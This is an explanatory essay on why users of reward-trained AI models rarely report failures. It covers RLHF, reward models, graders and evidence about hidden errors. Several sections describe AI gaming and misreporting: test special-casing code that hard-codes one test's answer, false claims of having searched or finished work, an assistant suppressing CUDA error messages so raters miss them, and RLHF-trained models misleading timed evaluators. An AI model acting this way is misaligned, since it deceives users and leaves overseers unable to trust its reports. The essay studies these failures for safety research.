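# Why users misled by a reward-trained AI model rarely report its failures

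## How an assistant is trained on approval, and how its users can report a failure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. Their developers train them partly on approval. People or automated graders score the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more common. This generally improves the answers, but it can also produce wrong answers that look right, because a score depends on what the grader picked up.

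Developers learn of wrong answers partly from users, who can click a thumbs-down button, write to support or complain in public. One argument in AI safety holds that users are a poor source of this information because they judge answers much as the paid judges did during training. On this view, users approve the same mistakes, so the developer hears least about the failures that training left in.

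### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model until it predicts well what comes next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model is good at continuing a text, which is a different skill from answering a question. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

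Those later stages are called post-training. The first is usually instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a set of good sample answers. Approval is first used in the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

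The team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors as raters. Raters are people a developer pays to compare or score a model's outputs, while users rely on the released model for their own tasks. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

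Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries out, far more than 40 people could supply. So the team fitted a second model to the comparisons, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The fit makes the gap between two numbers predict which answer a rater would prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

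Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. This fit uses only the raters' choices. If a rater preferred an answer with an invented fact because the answer read better, that comparison counts as much as any other.

The reward model often fails to match a rater's judgement, but human raters disagree with one another almost as often. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another in about 73% of cases.

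In the last step, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is "at best a proxy objective," in Lambert's words. With enough training against it, a language model will produce answers that score well without being good, which is usually called over-optimization.

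Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. Invented content fell from 41% to 21% on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. Raters identified the inventions with the source text in front of them, so the figure covers inventions that a reader could catch by checking the source. InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, a public test of truthful answering, so the gain extended to answers that could not be checked against the prompt. Where the aims conflicted, as when a user asked for something harmful, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

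### Rewards from graders and test suites

Human comparison is slow and expensive, so since 2024 developers have increasingly relied on automated graders, programs that score an output without a person reading it. The simplest kind checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against a key, or runs code against a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the correct outputs. Lambert and his co-workers on Tülu 3 named training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in the autumn of 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it famous soon after. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experiment in this field could use between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

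Other graders are language models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, OpenAI used such a grader after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. It scored its new models' answers for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and used the score as a reward in training. Graders of either kind make mistakes, and the system card warns that models may learn to "trick" them, because a successful attempt earns a high reward even if the model's reasoning showed that it was uncertain.

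Developers now use automated rewards alongside human ones. DeepSeek R1's last training stage mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes that model's improved behaviour over its predecessor partly to changes in the grading during reinforcement learning. A model is reward-trained if its developer used reinforcement learning, with any mix of these rewards, to tune it towards outputs that a rater, a reward model or an automated grader scores highly.

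### Three failures that can pass for good answers

Three behaviours come up again and again in the debate over what such training leaves behind. The examples here are invented.

Confident fabrication is an invented fact, source or quotation that the model states without any sign of doubt. For example, a student asks for a study of night shifts and nursing errors, and the assistant supplies "Halvorsen and Pike (2014), *Journal of Ward Medicine*, 22, 118–131". Neither the article nor the journal exists, but the reference has all the usual parts, so the student could discover this only by searching for it.

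A false tool claim is a model's statement that it searched, ran code or used some other tool when it did not. For example, a traveller asks about Sunday ferries, and the assistant replies that it checked the operator's timetable and found a sailing at 10:40, but the session record contains no search. The traveller has no reason to be surprised by the reply, because many assistants can now search the web. Even if there is a sailing at 10:40, the claim that the assistant checked the timetable is still false.

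Test special-casing is code that satisfies particular tests without solving the general problem. Suppose a programmer wants a function that counts the working days between two dates, and the test suite tries one pair of dates, for which the correct count is 23. The assistant writes:

```python
def working_days(start, end):
    if start == "2026-03-02" and end == "2026-04-01":
        return 23
    return 0
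```

The test passes, but the function returns nonsense for almost any other pair of dates. Anyone would notice the trick in four lines of code, but it can also appear in a change of several hundred lines, where it is easier to miss.

Developers have acknowledged this kind of behaviour in released products. OpenAI wrote that its earlier model o3 would sometimes make false claims about its actions or say it had completed tasks when it had not. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished work. That comparison does not show how many such cases remain.

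### How a failure can reach the developer

The quickest way to report a failure is the thumbs-down button beneath an answer. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's help pages, a user taps it, chooses "Select an issue" and follows the prompts. These instructions mainly cover content that may break the law or the terms of use, which users can also report through a web form. A Gemini user can open the help menu, choose "Report a problem", describe what went wrong and attach a screenshot. Specially trained teams at Google review the feedback along with the conversation. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can try them out in the Playground, but the thumbs-down button appears there only after the account owner turns on feedback, according to OpenAI's guide to sharing data. Users can then click it to send the whole conversation so far, including files.

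Developers sometimes ask users for feedback. A contributor to the OpenAI community forum thread *How does the Feedback really work?* described pop-up questions about how a conversation was going and split screens where the user picks the better of two answers, and said these choices go into further RLHF. This isn't a statement by OpenAI, but if it is right, users who choose between the two answers are doing the work of a rater.

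Many dissatisfied users don't explain what was wrong. They regenerate the answer, rephrase the question or switch to another model. A developer can log these actions but still has to guess the reason for them, since people also regenerate an answer because it was too long, or just to see another one. The logs can still be used for training. OpenAI continuously trains GPT-5's router, the component that decides which model handles a request, on signals that include when users switch models, how often they prefer one response to another and, as a separate signal, measured correctness.

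A more patient user can file a support ticket; Anthropic lists its support page as the way to contact the company. Programmers can often use a coding tool's issue tracker, a public list of faults that the tool's makers keep. A good entry gives the steps to reproduce the problem. Other users post a screenshot on a forum or on social media and hope that someone at the company sees it. Some just stop using the product, and the developer doesn't learn why unless it asks.

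Nearly all of these routes depend on the user being dissatisfied or suspicious. The student who copies Halvorsen and Pike into a bibliography is neither, so gives no feedback.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on complaints runs as follows.

1. Training on approval removes the errors that judges see and leaves those that they miss.
2. Users judge answers much as raters do.
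3. Users therefore rarely notice the errors that are left.
4. Of the errors that they do notice, users report only a small share.

The conclusion is that few complaints are weak evidence of few failures.

A wrong or dishonest output is a visible failure if a typical judge recognises it as bad on reading it, and a hidden failure if a typical judge approves it. The first premise is that approval training reduces visible failures much faster than hidden ones, so hidden failures make up a growing share of those that remain. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with RLHF on text, already raised part of this worry, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose judgements trained it. Their approval shows that the model has learned to satisfy them, and the training gives it an incentive to exploit quirks in the labelling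 process. The second premise extends this point from the raters to the public.

The number of complaints equals the number of failures, times the share that users notice, times the share of noticed failures that they report. Suppose, for illustration, that one assistant makes 10,000 errors in a week and users notice 5% of them, while another makes 1,000 and users notice half. If users report 2% of the errors they notice, the developer receives ten complaints in either case and, without other information, could not tell which assistant it had. This argument limits only what the developer can infer from a lack of complaints. A complaint that does arrive is still good evidence of the failure it describes.

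All four premises are in dispute. On the first, the evidence is mixed. Fabrication fell in InstructGPT, but in a later experiment evaluators approved more wrong answers after this kind of training than before it. On the second, Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters had not written the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. The third looks doubtful wherever users go on to run the code or look up the article. The fourth is disputed because a very small share of a very large public can amount to many reports.

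## Why training on approval leaves the errors that judges miss

The first premise is that approval training removes visible failures much faster than hidden ones. The judge gives hidden failures about the same marks as correct answers, so training does little to reduce them. The model can still improve a great deal, since the premise concerns only the errors that remain.

A stronger version of the argument says that training also creates new hidden failures, because a model that can't find the right answer can still raise its score by making a wrong one more convincing. The basic version requires little more than arithmetic, but the stronger one requires experimental evidence, and the main experiment on it is disputed.

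### Keeping only the approved answers

As an invented example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before any training on approval. It gets 600 right, and the rest are 250 visible failures and 150 hidden ones. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers, 90% of the hidden failures and 10% of the visible failures. The developer discards the rejected answers and trains the model until its new answers have the same mix as the approved ones.

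| Kind of answer | Before | Judge approves | Kept | Share of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 90% | 540 | 77.1% |
| Visible failure | 250 | 10% | 25 | 3.6% |
| Hidden failure | 150 | 90% | 135 | 19.3% |
| All | 1,000 | | 700 | 100% |

Of the 700 answers that the judge approves, 25 + 135 = 160 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 40% to about 23% (160/700), but hidden failures' share of the errors has risen from 37.5% (150 of 400) to about 84% (135 of 160).

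A user who judges these answers exactly as the rater did would notice 90% of visible failures and 10% of hidden ones. Of the original 400 errors, this user would notice 240 (225 visible and 15 hidden), or 60%. Of the 160 that remain after training, the user would notice 36 (22.5 visible and 13.5 hidden), or 22.5%. The model has improved, but its errors have become harder to see, even though the user is as careful as before.

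A developer who judged the model by complaints would think it had improved almost twice as much as it had. For every 1,000 answers, total errors fall from 400 to about 229 (43%), while the errors that the user notices fall from 240 to about 51 (79%). The errors that the user misses rise slightly, from 160 to about 177, because answers with hidden failures replace some of the rejected ones.

Each round of this filtering multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible failures by the ratio of their approval rates:

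(hidden / visible) after n rounds = (hidden / visible) at the start × (0.9 / 0.1)^n

One round of training raises the ratio of hidden to visible errors from 0.6 to 5.4, and a second raises it to 48.6. By then 98% of the errors are hidden, and the user notices fewer than 12% of them. But the judge approves hidden failures and correct answers at the same rate, so there is still one hidden failure for every four correct answers, and further rounds cannot bring the error rate below 20%.

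The filter only roughly represents reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. If visible and hidden failures share a cause, such as careless reading of the question, then training against the visible ones will reduce the hidden ones too. InstructGPT's better results on TruthfulQA may be an example. Training can also increase hidden failures by removing the slips that would have revealed a wrong answer. We can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect is larger.

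### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a careful, well-informed rater can approve a failure if the evidence of it is somewhere the rater doesn't look. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) derives mathematically what RLHF produces in that case.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its chips. The CUDA installation can fail. The rater sees only the log, and the assistant can add a few characters to the command that keep any error message out of it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the installation failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. A rater who thinks a silent failure unlikely will prefer that log to one with an error, and training then favours hiding the error.

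In the general theory, G(s) is the true value of everything that happened in a session s. The rater sees only an observation o of that session, forms a belief about which sessions could have produced it, and judges by the average value of those sessions:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′), summed over all sessions s′

B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater gives to session s′ after seeing o. With enough comparisons, the reward model recovers G_obs up to a constant. Training therefore maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the model's sessions, but the developer wanted to maximise J, the average of G.

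The rater overrates a session by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underrates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these two errors to define two failures, each relative to some reference model:

- **Deceptive inflation**: average E⁺ is higher than for the reference model, and so is J_obs. The rater overrates the model more, and the model scores better for it.
- **Overjustification**: average E⁻ is lower than for the reference model, and so is J. The rater underrates the model less, but the model has given up real value to make its good work visible.

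Their example of overjustification is an assistant that installs NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the rater tends to take an empty log as a sign that the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant does better by printing a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read.

The main theorem assumes that what happens in a session fully determines what the rater sees. It compares a model that is truly best (by J) with a model that looks best (by J_obs), where neither is best on the other measure. The model that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any session, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, so J_obs − J equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻. Going from the truly best model to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, which widens this gap. Average E⁺ must therefore rise, average E⁻ must fall,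 or both. A rise in average E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in average E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

A model can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without intending to deceive and without being worse than the reference model. The filtered model in the earlier example is one such case, with the unfiltered model as the reference. If a correct answer counts as 1, an error counts as 0, and the judge's approval rate is the estimate, average E⁺ rises from 0.16 to about 0.18 and J_obs from 0.70 to 0.87. The share of correct answers also rose, and nobody rewrote any answers to make them more persuasive.

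It is unclear how much of this applies to real assistants. The theorem concerns perfectly optimised models and unlimited comparisons, and it doesn't give the size of the effect. It also doesn't rule out that the whole effect is overjustification, which wastes effort but hides no errors. Lang and colleagues tested a remedy in which training accounts for what the rater can't see, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF failed to choose the best action in all four settings. The corrected version chose the best action in three but still hid errors in the fourth. In that setting, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant discarded the error messages, so the ratings couldn't show that raters disliked having them discarded.

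### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the stronger version of the premise on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They ran RLHF on two small models, each with seven billion parameters, and paid evaluators to judge the models' answers from before and after the training.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team trained one version with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer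 was right.

For the programming task, the team took problems from the APPS collection, which averages 34 tests per problem. The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests.

After RLHF, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in every setting, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, rose as follows.

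| Setting | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, false approvals rose by about 60% on both tasks.

The team counted false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The rise in false approvals therefore can't come from training removing the errors that were easy to spot, as it does in the filter example. On the same questions, the trained model gave wrong answers that more people believed.

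The evaluators' comments help to explain why. The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the model defended an answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote more tangled code after RLHF, so the students relied more on running tests. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator's first test exposed its error.

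The QuALITY evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the missed errors. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't produce it.

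### The bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found what they consider major bugs in its code. The worst affect the QuALITY task. The reward models scored answers and arguments without the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The training inputs that Wen and colleagues list in an appendix don't include the passage either. The code also cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the model in training saw it. When Chandna and her co-authors asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still settled the questions, it answered no in 86% to 89% of cases.

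The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could only teach the model to sound right. When choosing between two answers, the model was correct about half the time both before and after RLHF.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to over 70%, and they found no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, the model again did little better than guessing, but reward didn't rise as accuracy fell, as it had originally. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. The older model or its prompts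 must have contributed, so the result looks fragile.

The original researchers replied in the same post. They wrote that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They said they had not prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and that training software commonly cuts long texts short. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

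The reply is somewhat persuasive, since real raters do skip the checking. But a rater with the passage at hand will catch an invented quotation at least some of the time, which this reward model could never do. The experiment probably shows what happens when the judge can't check anything, and the size of the effect on QuALITY is a poor guide to its size in ordinary RLHF.

Chandna and colleagues call their evidence partial. They did not repeat the human study, and no later team appears to have done so. The corrected model was still wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and nobody seems to have measured whether those errors were easier or harder to spot than before. The rerun counts against the idea that RLHF teaches persuasion in place of accuracy, but it does not test the basic version of the premise, because accuracy improves in the filter example too. Chandna and colleagues also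 regard the general incentive to mislead as clearly real.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the task. The remaining evidence is a rise of 18 points among ten students. The increase in their error rates has a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

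*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the model before training. It also raised the frequency of four kinds of misleading language on a benchmark called Marketplace: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). Unlike the false approval rate, these frequencies don't show whether readers were misled.

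The evidence for the stronger version is therefore one fairly small programming study, some indirect support and a disputed result. The basic version depends much less on this evidence. It requires that judges approve some bad outputs about as readily as good ones, and that training against visible failures doesn't happen to remove hidden failures just as fast.

### Fabrication that begins in pretraining

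One objection is that models invent facts before anyone has approved or rejected an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining alone leads to errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors. Any pretrained model can serve as a classifier for it, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and his co-authors showed that, apart from some correction terms that are usually small,

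share of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies

Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. A model can't work these out and can only learn them from its training text. The error rate on such facts after pretraining is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate uses the number of facts that appear once to gauge how many never appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The team also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

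Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. On 1,000 questions where each guess has a 30% chance of being right, a model that guesses scores about 300 points and makes about 700 false statements, while a model that says "I don't know" scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

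The team's remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then score an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

None of this refutes the first premise, which concerns the errors that survive training, wherever they came from. In the filter example, the 150 hidden failures are there from the start. The argument about benchmarks does add a different reason that errors survive. A grader with an answer key gives a wrong guess no points, but the guess survives because admitting ignorance would have scored no better. The user has no key and sees only a confident answer, so the result is still a hidden failure, even though no judge approved it. Better raters would do little to reduce these errors, but a change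 in the scoring might do more.

Pretraining also explains some fabrications better than others. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that their earlier version of the bound gives no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, such as references to books and articles. Made-up references like "Halvorsen and Pike (2014)" therefore need another explanation, which could be a weakness in the model or a reward for answers that look complete. Pretraining could still cause them in some other way, because the bound is only a minimum.

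Kalai and colleagues also note that RLHF and similar methods have reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Many raters would recognise those errors, so the reduction fits the premise. An equally fast decline in obscure fabrications would count against it.

### Code that satisfies tests instead of people

The same filtering occurs when the judge is a test suite instead of a person, as it may be with test special-casing. In the simplest case, the suite passes every correct program and every special-cased one, and fails all the rest. With the same starting figures, 600 correct programs and 150 special-cased ones pass. After one round, the error rate is 20%, and the tests can't detect any of the remaining errors.

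Users may still catch these errors. The second premise compares users with human raters, but users have little in common with a test suite. For code, the argument must also assume that users check programs in much the same way as the automated grader does.

The APPS experiment gives some support for that link. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their students wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, so the researchers used the two simplest tests as the reward. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and only 0.49 with true correctness. The two easy tests therefore predicted students' approval better than the full test suite did. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote,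 although the model had never seen those tests.

Most of the programs the paper describes in detail were partly right, though, and handled the easy cases properly. By contrast, the function in the earlier example, which returns 23 for one pair of dates and 0 for everything else, would fail almost any test a user thought of. A payroll clerk who tried it on the dates for May would get 0 working days and know at once that something was wrong. Its flaw stays hidden only from users who run the same tests as the grader, or who see that the tests pass and don't check anything else.

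## Whether users judge answers as raters do

The second premise is that users judge answers much as raters do. The filter example assumed this by having the user approve hidden failures 90% of the time, the same rate as the judge. Real users differ from raters in what they know, what they can see and what happens to them afterwards, and even a moderate difference changes the result considerably.

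### The chance of making the same mistake

Shared misjudgement is the case in which a rater and a user approve the same bad output for the same reason. Its frequency depends on a conditional probability:

S = P(user misses the error | raters missed it)

Most of the errors left after training are ones that raters missed. If S is the share of rater-missed errors that the user also misses, the user notices about 1 − S of the remaining errors. S is an upper limit on shared misjudgement, because it also counts errors that the rater and the user miss for different reasons. For example, a rater may believe an invented figure that the user never reads.

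For S to be high, users must miss the same errors as raters, not just as many. Suppose a rater and a user each miss 40% of a model's errors. If they miss the same ones, S is 100%, and the user notices none of the errors the rater missed. If their misses are unrelated, S is only 40%, and the user notices 60% of the errors the rater missed, the same share as for errors in general.

In the filter example, 160 errors survived one round of training, 25 visible and 135 hidden. The user noticed 36 of them, so S was 77.5%. Now suppose that the user approves only 50% of hidden failures and, as before, 10% of visible ones:

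errors noticed = 25 × 0.9 + 135 × 0.5 = 22.5 + 67.5 = 90

This user notices about 56% of the 160 errors instead of 22.5%, and S falls to about 44%. The difference grows with more training. After a second round, this user still notices about half of the errors, about four times as many as the original user does.

The new user's complaints would still make the model look better than it is, but by less than the original user's complaints did. For every 1,000 answers, the errors the new user notices fall from 300 before training to about 129 after one round, a drop of 57%. The true drop was 43%, and the original user's complaints suggested 79%.

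No study seems to have measured S for a released assistant, so the existing evidence is indirect. To measure it, a researcher would have to collect answers that raters approved, have experts identify the wrong ones, and check whether the people who asked the questions noticed the errors.

### Where users are worse judges

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they usually can't check the reply by reading it. A developer can send medical answers to raters with medical training, but a patient who asks what a blood test means usually lacks that training and has only the answer to go on. Some users can check the reply, such as a programmer who asks for a routine script in a language she uses every day. In general, though, users' limited subject knowledge makes them worse judges than specialist raters, and probably no better than generalist ones.

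*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its explanation alone. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of 301 people recruited online saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

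The main measure was the chance that a person gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People who read the models' default explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' probabilities for their answers, which the participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

A second experiment varied the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the minimal version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the minimal version.

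Those who saw the multiple-choice questions also had to answer them with the model's help. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, theirs was right in 33% of cases and the model's in 39%.

People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, participants' ratings better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So part of the problem is that the default explanations leave out the doubt. If raters also prefer confident explanations, training on their approval won't reward the model for expressing doubt.

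These scores probably understate what users can do. The team told people not to look up the trivia answers, and it picked questions on which the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. All three models are also old. The participants were paid to judge, like raters, and most knew little about the subject, like users, so long explanations probably sway both groups. But the experiment doesn't show whether two people fall for the same wrong answers, which is what S measures.

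The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how similarly users and raters judge answers. If the students had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two students' verdicts would have been the square of their correlation with true correctness, 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. It was 0.63, so they tended to be wrong about the same programs. But the students had similar training and the same ten minutes, so a rater and a user chosen at random would presumably have less in common.

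In the QuALITY task, the general reward came from Chatbot Arena users, while the people misled were evaluators from Upwork. But the reward model was not given the passages, so the result shows only that what pleased one group could mislead another when training included no check on the facts.

Raters also tend to have the advantage in time, because they are there to judge and have a set number of minutes for it. Users can take as long as they like but want to get on with the task. Wen and his co-authors describe the typical judge on Chatbot Arena as an untrained, anonymous person who spends perhaps a minute, even though people go there to compare answers. Users gain the advantage only by working with the output for days or weeks.

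A developer can also give raters the full log of the assistant's searches and commands, while a user may see only a summary or the finished answer. Unless raters also see only the answer, they can judge better than users whether the assistant did what it claims.

### Where users are better judges

A rater reads a stranger's question, but the user knows what prompted it. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel near the station may have a 6 a.m. train to catch, and will reject a hotel whose reception opens at 8. A rater who doesn't know about the train may approve that hotel.

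Search companies pay people to label whether a page suits a query, but these labellers can miss what the searcher wanted. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) compared such labels at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, with the judgements of the people who had made the searches, using about 2.5 million pairs of results. Bing's best crowd workers, who had more training and closer oversight, were 19% more accurate in relative terms than typical ones. Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 with a carefully chosen prompt was 28% more accurate, so an automated grader isn't always further from the user than a human rater is.

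More labels don't help if all the labellers misunderstand the searcher in the same way. Thomas and colleagues give the example of people who search for a company's name to reach its website. Labellers who don't realise this give the website no credit.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test chatbots with their own prompts, suggests that the same problem affects conversations. Human judges agreed on the better answer about 94% of the time for the original prompts, but only 40% for prompts adapted to a particular user. When two judges pick different answers, at least one must disagree with the user. The sample was small and agreement varied widely, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

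Knowing the context therefore makes users better judges of whether an answer misread their question or ignored a constraint, but it helps them much less to spot a fabricated fact. A searcher is right by definition about what she was looking for, but a student can't tell from knowing what he asked for whether the *Journal of Ward Medicine* exists.

The user also has more to lose. The evaluators on the QuALITY task earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, whereas a user who relies on a wrong tax rule may have to pay a fine. The larger stake gives her more reason to check the answer, which usually makes her the better judge. But it can make her a worse one when she badly wants the answer to be true.

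Many users can also try the output by running the program, cooking the recipe or following the link, which makes some failures obvious at once. Raters can do this too if the developer allows the time, but seldom with the user's own files or kitchen. Trying the output makes users better judges, but not reliable ones. In the programming experiment, the students could run the code and still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

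Users eventually live with the consequences of an answer, which raters almost never see. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes by training two versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, as shopping assistants. For one version, a simulated customer compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out.

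The team then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shoppers couldn't see the product's features and had to ask the assistant about them. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then found out whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, the buyers chose to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

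| What the assistant's training rewarded | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Approval after the outcome was known | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

At first, the shoppers rated the two assistants almost equally. Their first ratings of the assistant trained on immediate approval did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served them. They gave very different ratings once they knew the outcome, so until then they had been as easy to mislead as the simulated customer.

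Liang and colleagues told the buyers the outcome immediately and plainly, but real consequences are rarely so clear. A real buyer may discover the problem months later and blame the shop instead of the AI. The experiment also used small models, and a simulated customer instead of human raters. It is better evidence that consequences can expose a hidden failure than of how often this happens.

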